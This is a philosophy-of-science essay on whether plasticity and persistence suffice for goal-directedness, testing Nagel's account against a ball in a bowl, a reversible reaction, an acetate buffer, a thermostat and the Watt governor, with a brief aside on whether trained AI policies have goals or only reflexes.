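# Balls in bowls, thermostats and the plasticity test for goal-directedness

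## Plasticity, persistence and the line between reflex and desire

People call a system goal-directed when they describe its activity by an end that it tends to reach. A falcon flies to catch prey, the kidneys work to keep the water content of the blood steady, and a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. Since the 1940s, philosophers and biologists have tried to state what such systems have in common. One of their answers, based mainly on behaviour, is that a system has a goal when it reaches the same end from many starting points and returns to its course after a disturbance.

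A marble in a bowl shows both plasticity and persistence. It rolls down from any point on the inner slope and settles at the bottom, and it settles there again after a push. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* treats the marble as a familiar example of a system that passes the behavioural test for goal-directedness but has no goal, and most people's first reaction is the same. Either the test leaves out something that falcons and kidneys have and marbles lack, or that reaction is mistaken. The same doubt arises over an AI system that reaches one outcome from many different situations. It might want the outcome, or it might only react to each situation in a way that leads there.

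### Nagel's two conditions

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, gave plasticity and persistence their standard form in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to them in his 1977 Dewey Lectures. In Bedau's paraphrase, behaviour is plastic with respect to a goal state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to internal or external changes that threaten to keep it from that state. One can therefore observe plasticity by comparing separate runs of a system, and persistence by seeing how the system responds to interference during a single run. Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) defines a disturbance as a change that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it, so a breeze that would leave the falcon on course without any compensation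 does not test persistence.

Nagel's own example was the water content of the blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. After a long drink, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release less; after heavy sweating, both changes are reversed. This is plasticity, because the blood can return to about 90 per cent from above or below, and by different mixtures of the two adjustments. If the animal drinks again while its blood is on the way back, the present rates would leave the water content too high, so the kidneys and muscles change their rates and the content resumes its approach to 90 per cent. This is persistence, and it has limits, since a failing kidney or a large enough loss of water will prevent the return.

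Tugby's *Teleology* reconstructs the formal version, which starts from a system S, its environment E and a state G of the system. S has parts A, B, C and so on, each of which can be in different states. The state of S at a given moment is the list of its parts' states, (Ax, By, Cz). When S is in G, a "primary variation" is a change in one entry that would take S out of G if the other entries stayed the same. S is "directively organised" towards G if, after any primary variation within a certain range, the other parts change so that S later returns to G or is on its way back.

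Let A be the blood's uptake of water from the gut, B the rate at which the kidneys remove water and C the rate at which the muscles release it. A drink raises A. If B and C stayed fixed, the blood's water content would climb past 90 per cent, but B rises and C drops, so the content falls back. Changes in the environment count as one further variable. The range of variations the system can compensate for may be wide or narrow, so directive organisation comes in degrees. Nagel also required that G be distinctive of the system, not an accidental state of it, and that the variables be independent of one another. He used the independence condition to exclude the marble.

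The definition covers what a system would do as well as what it has done. Nagel wrote that if more or less water had entered the blood, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have adjusted their activity accordingly. An animal that has never gone thirsty is still disposed to cope with thirst.

Later writers differ somewhat on what persistence means. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), which follows Nagel, describes it as the tendency to return to a trajectory after a perturbation. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, sets a stricter standard that includes getting round obstacles. In his example, a rat in a maze with food at the centre finds another way if a passage is closed and climbs over a hurdle put in front of it. When "persistence" is used without further comment, it usually means only returning to course after a push.

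### A test without minds or future causes

In *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*, a 1945 chapter republished under this title in 2018, the biologist E. S. Russell listed five marks of directive activity. Action stops when the goal is reached. It usually continues if the goal is not reached. If one method fails, another may replace it. The same goal can be reached in different ways and from different starting points. Conditions limit the activity but do not determine it.

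Some of Russell's cases are better than the list. A beetle on its back struggles until it is upright, but it stops if it is given something to cling to, so the activity ends when an end state is reached, not when a fixed series of movements is complete. *Stentor*, a single-celled animal, bends away from a stream of irritating particles. If they keep coming, it reverses the beat of its cilia, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims off. The order of the first two reactions can change. Using different kinds of action for the same end is called means-variability, and it is a stronger property than plasticity. Russell also reported a pair of sparrows that rebuilt their nest in the same spot in his roof gutter every time it was cleared away. They persisted without any variation, and he saw no need to suppose conscious effort in such cases.

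Russell held that only living things show directiveness and that no mechanism could explain it. His successors kept his marks of directiveness but dropped both claims. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had already tied purposive behaviour in both animals and machines to negative feedback. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) traces the roots of their paper to behaviourist philosophy and psychology. Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) defined directiveness by what a system would do under changed conditions. Richard Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) used "variancy" for the range of conditions under which a system still reaches its end; the wider the range, the more plastic the behaviour.

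Nagel combined these ideas in what he called, in 1977, the system-property view. On this view, a system is goal-directed because of how its parts are currently organised. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate it with Nagel's homing torpedo. When the target ship moves, the angle of the sound field changes, and several parts of the torpedo interact to turn the rudder and restore the course. The definition does not include a designer's intention or an evolutionary past. A system that came together by accident could therefore qualify, and, as Tugby notes from Rosenblueth and Wiener, a weapon could be organised to kill people whom its designer never meant to harm.

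One reason not to stop at "the falcon wants the prey" is an old problem about causation. If a future goal explains present activity, then something that has not yet happened appears to be causing something now. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes Nagel's remark that critics equated teleology with the belief that "future events are active agents in their own realization". Kodaj explains why this belief cannot be right. A foetus that dies at three months was developing towards an end that never came about, and an event that never occurs cannot cause anything. Goal-directed processes often fail, so whatever makes them goal-directed must already be present while they run.

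One could explain goal-directed behaviour by an intention in a mind, since the intention exists before the goal is reached. Nagel called this the intentional view. He granted its appeal but rejected it as a general account because most cases of goal-directedness involve no mind that could have the intention. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds Nagel's example of the tadpole convincing, since the process that turns a tadpole into a frog does not much resemble a desire or a belief. The intentional view also risks circularity. Intending is itself a way of being directed at an end, so an account of goals that relies on intentions explains one purposive notion by another. Many supporters of the systems approach hoped to use goal-directedness to explain how mental states come to be about anything, so they needed a test for goal-directedness that did not refer to minds.

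The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed a third option, that a process is goal-directed when a programme, above all a genetic one, controls it. Nagel objected that an inborn programme controls the knee jerk, which has no goal. According to Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel's reason was that the reflex lacks persistence. Nagel also complained that nobody can observe the programme, whereas anyone can place a system in new situations and watch. Okasha rightly rejects this second complaint, because it confuses how people tell that something has a goal with what having a goal consists in. But the same distinction raises a problem for Nagel's own view. Plasticity and persistence are good evidence of a goal because observers can check for them, but this does not establish that having a goal is nothing more than meeting those two conditions, a difference that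 begins to matter in the case of the marble.

### Attractors and negative feedback

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from all nearby starting points. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor for the marble. In negative feedback, a measured deviation from some value causes a change that reduces the deviation. This value is the set point, which in a thermostat is the temperature on the dial.

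A little mathematics shows how close the two ideas are to plasticity and persistence. Let x be the temperature of a room and s the set point, and suppose for simplicity that the heating or cooling is proportional to the deviation:

dx/dt = −k(x − s), with k greater than zero.

The solution is x(t) = s + (x(0) − s)e^(−kt). The starting temperature x(0) appears only in a term that shrinks towards zero, so every start leads to s. This is plasticity. A sudden draught in effect sets a new x(0), and the same decay begins again, which is persistence. But the equation describes only where a system goes, not what takes it there. A marble moving through thick syrup near the bottom of a bowl obeys an equation of the same form, with s as the lowest point, although nothing in the bowl measures a deviation.

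### From reflexes to desires

Whether a system desires anything is a separate question from whether it is goal-directed, and it has its own literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is the action-based one. Pettit's *Desire* (1998) describes the underlying idea as defining desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action, rather than by any particular feeling. The theory starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that the primitive sign of wanting is "trying to get". But someone can crave a mango without trying to get one, so the simple version of the theory holds that to desire p is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p.

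Being disposed to bring something about is not enough for desiring it. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but it does not follow that she desires to. The usual fix, which Michael Smith has worked out most clearly, adds belief, so that to desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring about p. Dennis Stampe offered a counterexample. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way because of that belief, though he has no desire to double fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire is a state whose function is to produce the action, whether or not it succeeds in doing so. On this account, the player's belief does not count as a desire to double fault because causing double faults is not its function.

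The difficulty over stuttering also applies to reflexes. A reflex is a fixed response to a kind of stimulus that does not depend on what the response will achieve. A puff of air makes the eyelids close, which protects the eye. According to the simple theory, a person who blinks is disposed to protect her eye, and so desires to protect it. But people also blink when an object flies towards them behind a pane of glass, even when they know it cannot reach them. Someone who desires to protect her eyes puts on goggles, turns her head, or asks whoever is blowing the air to stop, and if she learns that the goggles leak, she does something else.

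In a single episode the two dispositions can look alike, since each produces a movement that protects the eye. They differ when circumstances vary, because the reflex is tied to a particular movement and the desire to the result. A theory that defines desire by action therefore needs flexible behaviour to identify the result desired. The word "whatever" in the second version of the theory provides this flexibility, because what the agent does then depends on what it believes will bring about the result.

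That works for people, but when an animal's or a machine's beliefs are themselves in dispute, we have to rely more on flexible behaviour, and plasticity alone is too weak a test. Even the blink is plastic with respect to closed lids, because the eyelids end up closed whether they started wide open or half shut. Means-variability excludes the blink, but it admits *Stentor*, a single cell. Russell was willing to speak of something like "practical judgment" in that case. A philosopher who disagrees must say what more a desire requires.

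A system can be goal-directed without desiring anything. The regulation of water in the blood is a textbook case of goal-directedness, and nobody supposes that the kidneys desire anything. Okasha draws the same distinction within biology, noting that students of animal behaviour who ask whether a rat's behaviour is "goal-directed" are asking whether it results from a mental representation of the goal, a much narrower question than Nagel's. Some theories also allow desire without any disposition to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Galen Strawson's view that a creature which never acts could have desires if it were disposed to feel pleasure and displeasure, and Timothy Schroeder's view that desires are mechanisms of reward-based learning, which a creature unable to move could also have. On either theory, evidence that a system steers towards an outcome does not settle whether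 it wants that outcome.

In AI research, a policy is the rule by which a system turns inputs into actions. Today that rule is usually a neural network, which developers train by repeatedly adjusting its numerical settings so that its actions score well. A trained policy may then reach the same outcome from thousands of starting points in one of two ways. The network may compute which action leads to the outcome in the current situation, or training may have attached a suitable response to each kind of input, so that many reflexes together produce plastic behaviour. An observer could not tell the two apart in situations like those of training. The difference would appear where a familiar input calls for an unfamiliar action, for example if the knob that always opened the door now locks it.

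## How a ball, a chemical equilibrium and a thermostat pass the test

A ball in a bowl, a simple chemical reaction and a thermostat all pass the behavioural test for plasticity and persistence. A chemical buffer mostly fails it, although it seems at first to belong with them.

### The ball

Let x be the ball's distance from the lowest point of the bowl, counted as negative on one side, and v its velocity. Near the bottom, the slope pushes the ball back with a force proportional to its distance, −kx. Friction and air resistance oppose its motion, and a simple model makes their force proportional to velocity, −cv. Newton's second law then gives

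m x'' + c x' + k x = 0,

where m is the mass, x' is the velocity v, x'' is the acceleration, and m, c and k are all positive.

One can solve this equation, but the ball's energy shows the outcome more directly. The energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², the energy of motion plus the energy of height. Its rate of change is

dE/dt = mvx'' + kxv = v(mx'' + kx) = −cv².

The last step uses the equation of motion, mx'' + kx = −cv. Since v² is never negative, the energy never rises, and it falls at the rate cv² whenever the ball is moving. The ball can remain at rest only at x = 0, because anywhere else the force −kx sets it moving again and the energy keeps falling. The ball therefore ends at the bottom wherever in the bowl it starts.

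Suppose the ball weighs 10 grams and the bowl has a radius of 20 centimetres, which makes k about 0.49 newtons per metre, and let c be 0.01 kilograms per second. If we ignore the ball's spin, a ball released 5 centimetres from the bottom completes a swing about every 0.9 seconds, and after ten seconds its swings reach only a third of a millimetre. A flick that sends the resting ball off at 30 centimetres per second carries it about 4 centimetres up the side. The same argument applies from its new position, velocity and energy, and ten seconds later the ball is again almost still at the bottom. A hard enough flick sends it over the rim, but this does not disqualify the ball, because persistence only requires it to return within limits, and the same is true of kidneys.

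The flick also meets Tugby's definition of a disturbance. At the bottom of the bowl, the slope exerts no sideways force on the ball. If that force had stayed at zero after the flick, the ball would have come to rest somewhere else. This happens on a level table, where k is zero and the same ball rolls 30 centimetres and stays there. On top of an upturned bowl, k is negative and the slightest push sends the ball away for good. So a ball passes the test only if it is on a surface that curves upwards around a lowest point.

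On a more demanding reading, plasticity requires reaching the goal under different environmental conditions, not merely from different positions in one environment. Tugby's *Teleology* credits the philosopher Justin Garson with the observation that Braithwaite meant this. The ball meets this requirement too. On the Moon, k would be about a sixth as large, and in a bowl of oil, c would be much larger, but the energy argument requires only that both be positive. The ball would still reach the bottom, more slowly or with fewer swings. A cork ball in a bowl of water would float away, but this is again a limit that the test allows.

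Without friction (c = 0), the ball's energy would stay constant, so it would swing forever instead of settling at the bottom, and each push would permanently change the size of its swing. Bedau counts a frictionless pendulum as an equilibrium system whose equilibrium state is regular swinging. But a gust of wind would permanently change that swing, so the pendulum is persistent only in the loose sense that it keeps swinging about the same point, which makes it a worse example than a ball with friction.

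### The reaction and the buffer

Suppose that a substance A turns into B, and B turns back into A. Per unit of time, A converts at three times the amount of A present, and B converts at one times the amount of B. If A and B also stand for the amounts, and N for their total, then

dA/dt = −3A + B = −3A + (N − A) = −4(A − N/4).

This equation has the same form as the earlier one for a heated room, with N/4 in place of the set point. In one unit of time, any gap between the amount of A and one quarter of the total shrinks to less than 2 per cent of its original size. A flask that starts with 100 units of A and no B ends with 25 of A and 75 of B, and so does a flask that starts with 100 of B and no A.

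The reaction continues in both directions at that point. The 25 units of A turn into B at a rate of 75, and the 75 units of B turn back into A at the same rate, so the amounts stay constant. SERC's *Chemical Equilibrium Misconceptions*, a teaching guide from Carleton College, lists the idea that nothing happens at equilibrium as a common mistake. It also states that the equilibrium constant equals the forward rate constant divided by the reverse one. Here that constant is the ratio of B to A, which is 3, so A makes up one quarter of the total.

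Adding 40 units of A to the settled flask brings it to 65 of A and 75 of B, so A converts at a rate of 195 and B still at 75. A keeps converting faster than B until the flask holds 35 of A and 105 of B, and A is again a quarter of the whole. The proportion of A has returned to its earlier value, but the amount has risen from 25 units to 35. The flask is therefore persistent with respect to the proportion of A but not its amount. Anyone who applies the test has to choose the end state first, and that choice can decide the result.

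The University of Oxford's *Chemical Equilibrium* explains the balance with a story about a boy and an old man who throw crabapples at each other over a fence. The boy is quicker, so apples pile up on the old man's side, where they become easier to reach, while the boy has to run around for the few on his. They eventually reach a stand-off, in which equal numbers of apples cross in each direction. In this version of the story, the same stand-off follows if the boy has cleared his yard before the battle begins. Both throwers have goals, but neither is aiming for the stand-off. A system can therefore settle into an end state that none of its parts aims for, even when those parts have goals, which molecules do not.

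A buffer is a solution that resists changes in acidity. Chemists measure acidity by pH, on which a lower number means a more acidic solution and each whole step means ten times as many free hydrogen ions. Take a buffer with 0.10 M (moles per litre) of acetic acid and 0.10 M of acetate, the ion that remains when acetic acid gives up a hydrogen ion. Its pH is

pH = 4.76 + log₁₀([acetate]/[acetic acid]),

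and since the two concentrations are equal, the logarithm is zero and the pH is 4.76. If a chemist adds 0.01 M of a strong acid, acetate takes up more than 99.9 per cent of the new hydrogen ions and becomes acetic acid. The concentrations are now 0.09 M and 0.11 M, and the pH is about 4.67. The same dose in pure water would have taken the pH from 7 to 2.

The buffer resists the change in pH but does not undo it. The pH stays at 4.67 after the first dose and falls to 4.58 after the second. By the tenth, the acetate has run out and the pH is below 3. The buffer therefore has no persistence with respect to a pH of 4.76.

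One could make the buffer pass by choosing a looser end state, such as any pH between 4.5 and 5. The first dose would have taken the solution out of that range if the acetate had not reacted, but the solution is still within it. Under Nagel's formal definition, that is successful compensation. However, the third dose takes the pH just below 4.5, and nothing in the solution brings it back. Disturbances accumulate in a buffer, whereas a ball flicked ten times still settles where it started.

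### The thermostat

In some older wall thermostats, the sensor is a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends with the temperature. When the room is cold enough, the strip touches an electrical contact and switches the boiler on. When the room is warm enough, the strip bends away and switches the boiler off. Turning the dial to a new set point moves the contact, so the strip meets it at a different temperature. The energy for heating comes from the boiler's fuel, which is separate from the sensor and switch.

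The equation for a heated room in the previous section made the heating proportional to the deviation. With a switch, it becomes

dT/dt = −0.1(T − 5) + 3u,

where T is the room's temperature, time is in hours, and u is 1 when the boiler is on and 0 when it is off. It is 5 degrees outside, the room loses a tenth of the difference every hour, and the boiler adds 3 degrees an hour. With the dial at 20, let the switch close at 19.5 and open at 20.5. At 20 degrees, the room gains 1.5 degrees an hour with the boiler on and loses 1.5 with it off, so it drifts up and down through the one-degree band, taking about 40 minutes each way. A room that starts at 10 degrees ends in this band, and so does one that starts at 25. If someone opens a window and the room cools to 15, it takes about two and a half hours to get back after the window is shut.

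If it is colder than about −10 degrees outside, the boiler could run all day without bringing the room up to 20. If it is 30 degrees outside, the boiler stays off and the room warms to 30, because a thermostat that controls only heating can do no more for a warm room than stop heating it. When a warm room does fall back to 20, it is because heat leaks out through the walls, as passively as the ball rolls downhill. Adding an air conditioner would give the system a second kind of action, but each kind would still correct only one direction of error. If the boiler fails, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room, whereas Russell's *Stentor* had several ways to escape the irritating particles.

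The thermostat differs more clearly from the ball in its energy supply. The push that lifts the ball up the side of the bowl also supplies the energy that brings it back down. A draught only cools the room, so the energy to warm it again comes from the boiler. Tugby quotes the philosopher Richard Taylor, who wrote in 1950 that a thermostat "controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature". The control depends on a small signal from the sensor, so it can fail in ways that the ball's return can't. For instance, a lamp next to the sensor keeps the boiler off while the rest of the room gets cold.

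A thermostat's set point is also separable, meaning that one can change it and leave everything else alone. Living Control Systems, a publisher of work on feedback control, gives the example of a car's cruise control. When the driver presses the "set" button, the system represents the car's current speed with an electrical signal and then holds the car to that speed. The driver supplies the goal, just as a householder does by turning a thermostat's dial. By contrast, to move the ball's resting place, someone has to tilt or reshape the bowl, which changes the forces on the ball. SERC notes that heating a reaction can change its equilibrium constant, but heating does so by changing the reaction rates, and nothing in the flask holds the value of one quarter separately from those rates.

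| System | Many starts | Many routes | Undoes a disturbance | Different kinds of action | Separable set point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Yes, inside the rim | Yes, straight, curved or swinging | Yes | No | No |
| Reaction between A and B | Yes, any mixture | Two, from too much A or too little | Yes, for the proportion of A | No | No |
| Acetate buffer | No, the final pH depends on the acid added | No | No, it only limits the change | No | No |
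| Heating thermostat | Yes, within the boiler's power | Two, from above or below | Yes, to within a band | No, unless it also controls cooling | Yes, the dial |

The ball has more routes to its end state than the thermostat does. It can cross the bowl in endlessly many ways, while a room can only get warmer or colder. So a greater variety of routes cannot explain why people more readily credit the thermostat with a goal.

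### The liberality objection

The liberality objection to the behavioural test is that it counts too many things as goal-directed. Lee and McShea call this fault "overbreadth" and illustrate it with the ball in the bowl.

1. If plasticity and persistence are enough for goal-directedness, then any system that has both with respect to some end state is goal-directed.
2. A ball in a bowl has both with respect to resting at the bottom.
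3. A ball in a bowl is not goal-directed.
4. Therefore, plasticity and persistence are not enough for goal-directedness.

The argument is valid, and the first premise only defines "enough". The energy calculation establishes the second premise if persistence means returning to course after a push. If persistence also required getting round obstacles, as Kodaj's standard does, the ball would fail because a ridge in the bowl would stop it. Most writers offer little support for the third premise beyond expecting readers to agree with it. Tugby doubts that such examples can support firm conclusions, because they depend on intuitions about what falls under a concept. Some philosophers reject the premise and call the ball slightly goal-directed.

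Nagel had a general reason for excluding the ball. Bedau quotes him as admitting that the two conditions hold in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". Bedau also quotes a stronger remark from the same page, that the label would apply to "well nigh all processes", not just those that restore an equilibrium, and would be superfluous because it would distinguish nothing.

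The stronger remark is overstated. After a disturbance, a ball on a level table does not return to its original position, and a buffer does not return to its original pH, so even the unmodified test draws a distinction. The weaker remark is true, and it is a serious objection. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature from any higher temperature, and does so again if reheated. A stretched spring returns to its original length. If these have goals, then having a goal in this sense does not distinguish kidneys and falcons from coffee and springs, and drawing that distinction was one of the main reasons for wanting a definition.

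Bedau also points out that a defective system may be plastic and persistent with respect to a state that is not its goal. Suppose the boiler in the example breaks down. The second term of the equation disappears, and the room settles at the outside temperature of 5 degrees from every starting temperature and after every disturbance. Under the test, the heating system would then count as directed at the outside temperature. Most people would say that it is still meant to keep the room at 20 degrees and is failing, and this judgement does not depend on any intuition about balls.

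Excluding every system that tends to a steady state would exclude too much. The kidneys' regulation of water in the blood also tends to a steady state, and it is Nagel's own model of a goal-directed process. Bedau uses the term "equilibrium problem" for the task of finding a condition that excludes equilibrium systems without goals, such as the ball, and keeps those with goals, such as the kidneys.

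Okasha thinks a definition of goal-directedness should do more than exclude the ball in a bowl. It should also pick out one goal for each process and allow for goals that the system never reaches, as when a salmon heads for a stream that has dried up. In his view, no version of Nagel's approach meets all three requirements. The ball shows how hard it is to pick out one goal. It comes to rest at the lowest point of the bowl, in the state of least energy and perhaps on top of the maker's mark. Its behaviour gives no reason to choose one of these descriptions over the others.

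Writers often mention the thermostat together with the ball, but usually for a different purpose. The ball is a counterexample to the behavioural test for goal-directedness, while many of the same writers accept the thermostat as goal-directed. Tugby lists it with the homing missile among the standard examples, and Lee and McShea treat the temperature of a house with thermostat-driven heating and cooling as goal-directed.

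The thermostat is a problem for the simple action-based theory of desire. If switching on a boiler counts as acting, the thermostat is disposed to act so as to bring the room to 20 degrees, and the theory implies that it has a desire. Most people deny that it does and conclude that the theory is too liberal. Adding belief to the theory helps only if the thermostat's bent strip is not a belief that the room is cold, and a defender of the theory would then have to explain what the strip lacks.

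Requiring a sensor, a switch and a separate supply of energy would exclude the ball from the goal-directed systems, but the thermostat would still qualify, so the objection about its supposed desire would remain.

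## The view that the ball is too simple to have a goal

One reply to the liberality objection keeps plasticity and persistence but adds that a system has a goal only if it returns to its end state because its parts respond to one another. This separates a falcon, in which what one part does depends on the state of the others, from a ball in a bowl, which is a single object on a curved surface. The condition fits the system-property view, and one can check it by taking a system apart, but it is hard to state precisely.

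### Negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, looked to negative feedback for the missing condition. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had tried during the war to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the gap between a present state and an intended one.

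The 1943 paper first divides behaviour by its source of energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its response, and passive if the energy comes directly from whatever acted on the object, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to some final condition. The paper admits that this definition is vague and relies on examples. A clock has a use, but its hands are not heading for any final position, and a person can fire a gun at random. But a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback guides it, meaning that it is "controlled by the margin of error at which the object stands" with respect to the goal.

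Read literally, that phrase fits the ball, since the ball's distance x from the bottom determines the slope's force, −kx, at every moment. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, offered a paraphrase that fits the ball almost as well. He wrote that an object is under negative feedback when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly "to oppose whatever it is doing". A ball that rolls up the side of the bowl changes its own position, and at the new position the slope slows it down. Only the word "indirectly" might exclude this case.

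Rosenblueth and colleagues divided behaviour into active and passive in their 1943 scheme, and this excludes the ball before feedback is considered. The ball's behaviour is passive because all the energy for its return comes from the flick. They also wrote of "signals from the goal", and no signal travels from the bottom of the bowl to the ball. But they did not say how a signal differs from a push, and without that distinction the feedback condition does little to exclude the ball.

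The feedback condition may also exclude too much. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nothing it sees during the strike could alter the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they had just said that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the snake's look at the frog before it strikes counts as a signal from the goal. The strike supports Mayr's view, reported by Okasha, that feedback merely makes a goal-directed process more precise, and that what matters is the mechanism that starts the process. However, a snake that misses and aims again corrects its error, so one can keep the feedback condition by applying it to the whole hunt.

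Rosenblueth and colleagues also described how feedback can fail. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and overshoot further. They compared this with the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

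A delay can produce the same failure. Suppose a system heats or cools a room in proportion to the deviation x from the set point, but its thermometer reports the temperature a time τ late:

dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

Any swings die away if kτ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is greater. With k at 2 per hour, the room settles if the delay τ is half an hour, but if the delay is an hour, the temperature swings further and further from the set point until the heater and cooler reach their limits.

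A ball in a bowl cannot swing more and more widely after a flick, because its energy never rises. Swings can grow only if the correction can draw on a supply of energy, so growing swings are one way to tell a powered system from a passive one. This also suggests that the energy division in the 1943 paper deserves more attention than it has received, since discussion has usually focused on feedback.

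### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel borrowed a different condition from Sommerhoff, which requires variables to be "orthogonal", or independent. Two variables are orthogonal if, within certain limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the other at the same moment. Okasha calls the requirement "somewhat obscure" but explains that it is meant to exclude processes that simply follow from a physical law. The best argument for it is that the correction in a goal-directed system matches the disturbance only because of how the system is put together, since the laws of nature alone would have permitted a mismatch.

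Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which holds a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. When the load on the engine drops, the engine speeds up and the arms swing outwards. This partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows down. When the load increases, the engine slows, the arms drop, and the valve opens.

If the arms have length L and hinge at the spindle, their angle θ from the vertical in steady rotation satisfies

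cos θ = g / (ω²L),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's rate of rotation. Let L be 30 centimetres, and let the spindle turn once for each turn of the engine's wheel. At 59 revolutions a minute the arms stand at 30 degrees, and at 65 they stand at 45 degrees. In the coupled machine, then, each speed in this range goes with one spread of the arms.

Suppose a mechanic disconnects the governor. The engine can run at 65 revolutions a minute while the arms hang straight down, or stand idle while someone spins the spindle by hand. Bedau quotes Nagel as saying that no known law of nature then makes the spread of the arms depend on the speed of the engine. The linkage connects two variables that are independent as far as those laws are concerned. Nagel added that if this connection were itself a law of nature, the machine would no longer count as goal-directed.

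For the ball, the corresponding variables are its distance from the bottom and the force that pushes it back. With the bowl and ball of the previous section, the force at 5 centimetres is about 0.025 newtons. The bowl, the ball and the distance together determine the force from the slope. On Nagel's account, the ball's return therefore follows from the law of gravity, while the engine's return to its proper speed depends on the linkage.

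This contrast depends on which variables we choose. The equation for the arms comes from the laws of mechanics and holds whether or not the spindle is connected to the engine. So if we describe the disturbance as a change in the speed of the spindle, the spread of the arms is not independent of it. The governor passes only if we describe the disturbance as a change in the engine. That choice is reasonable, since the load acts on the engine, but it doesn't follow from the independence condition.

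The condition also depends on what counts as a law. In *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Suppes says that Nagel required independence only relative to known laws, and that Nagel regarded this as "an honest admission of a common state of science". Taken strictly, this requirement means that a new discovery in physics could deprive a system of its goal without changing the system. Nagel had noticed something similar in 1961, in a passage that Suppes quotes. He recalled that physicists before Newton thought that falling bodies and rising smoke were directed to their natural places, and he left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis. A defender can avoid the oddity by requiring independence relative to all laws, known or unknown, which implies that people who thought smoke had a goal were mistaken.

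Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, approved of the system-property view as a whole and called plasticity, persistence and independence "reasonable requirements". He valued them because they define goal-directedness without biological or purposive terms, so explanations of goal-directed processes in biology can have the same structure as explanations in physics. In 2012 he added that control theory and operational research use physics and mathematics to serve goals, and that robots will work on purposeful principles although their materials are not biological. The robots support Nagel's case better than the mathematics does, because a method for finding the cheapest bridge design serves the engineer's goal without giving the bridge a goal of its own. Suppes does not discuss the marble in either piece, so his approval does not show that independence excludes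 it.

### Bedau's six readings

Bedau complains that Nagel never made clear which variables must be independent, so he tries the possibilities in turn. He calls forces that push a system away from its end state "deflecting" and forces that bring it back "restoring". Each of his six conditions, S1 to S6, is meant to exclude equilibrium systems without goals.

S1 requires at least two independent variables of any kind to govern the system. This excludes the simplest pendulum and the marble. Bedau's first counterexample is a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band, which changes length with the temperature. His second is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, so gravity's pull on the bob changes slightly as the balloon rises and falls. Temperature and the air pressure that controls the balloon's height are both independent of gravity. Both pendulums therefore satisfy S1, but nobody would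 say that warming a rubber band gives a pendulum a goal. Bedau adds that most real pendulums satisfy S1, as does a marble in a bowl that rocks on a pond.

This argument succeeds because temperature and height alter how fast the bob swings but do not help return it to the point below its support. S2 therefore requires two independent *restoring* forces. Gravity alone restores the rubber-band and balloon pendulums, whereas both the kidneys and the muscles correct the blood's water content. Against S2, Bedau describes a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism pull the bob back independently, but adding a magnet does not give the pendulum a goal, just as adding a rubber band does not.

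S2 has another fault, which Bedau does not mention. A Watt governor corrects an engine's speed through a single variable, the opening of the steam valve, and a heating thermostat corrects a room's temperature only by switching the boiler on or off. S2 would exclude both, including Nagel's own example. Several means of correction may make a system more reliable or versatile, but a system with only one can still have a goal.

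S3, which requires the restoring variables to be independent but coordinated, comes closest to the idea that the parts must respond to one another. It excludes the magnetic pendulum, since gravity does not adjust to the magnet. Bedau objects that it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond to the water content of the blood but not directly to each other. He also says that some complicated equilibrium systems satisfy S3 without having goals, but he refers to another of his papers for these.

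One might reply that the kidneys and muscles do respond to each other, through the blood. If the muscles stop adjusting while an animal keeps drinking, the water content climbs further above 90 per cent, and the kidneys work harder. The magnetic pendulum, however, behaves in the same way. Let gravity pull the bob back with a force ax and the magnet with a force bx, and let a steady wind push it with a force F. The bob rests where

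ax + bx = F.

If someone removes the magnet, the bob moves further out until ax = F, where gravity also provides the force that the magnet used to provide. A reading of "coordinated" loose enough to cover the blood therefore also covers the pendulum, so Bedau's objection to S3 stands.

S4 instead requires the variables that deflect the system to be independent of those that restore it. According to Bedau, this excludes every pendulum considered so far, but also most systems with goals. When a system with a goal is working, its correction matches the disturbance, so the two cannot vary independently. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had raised this objection against Nagel in 1976.

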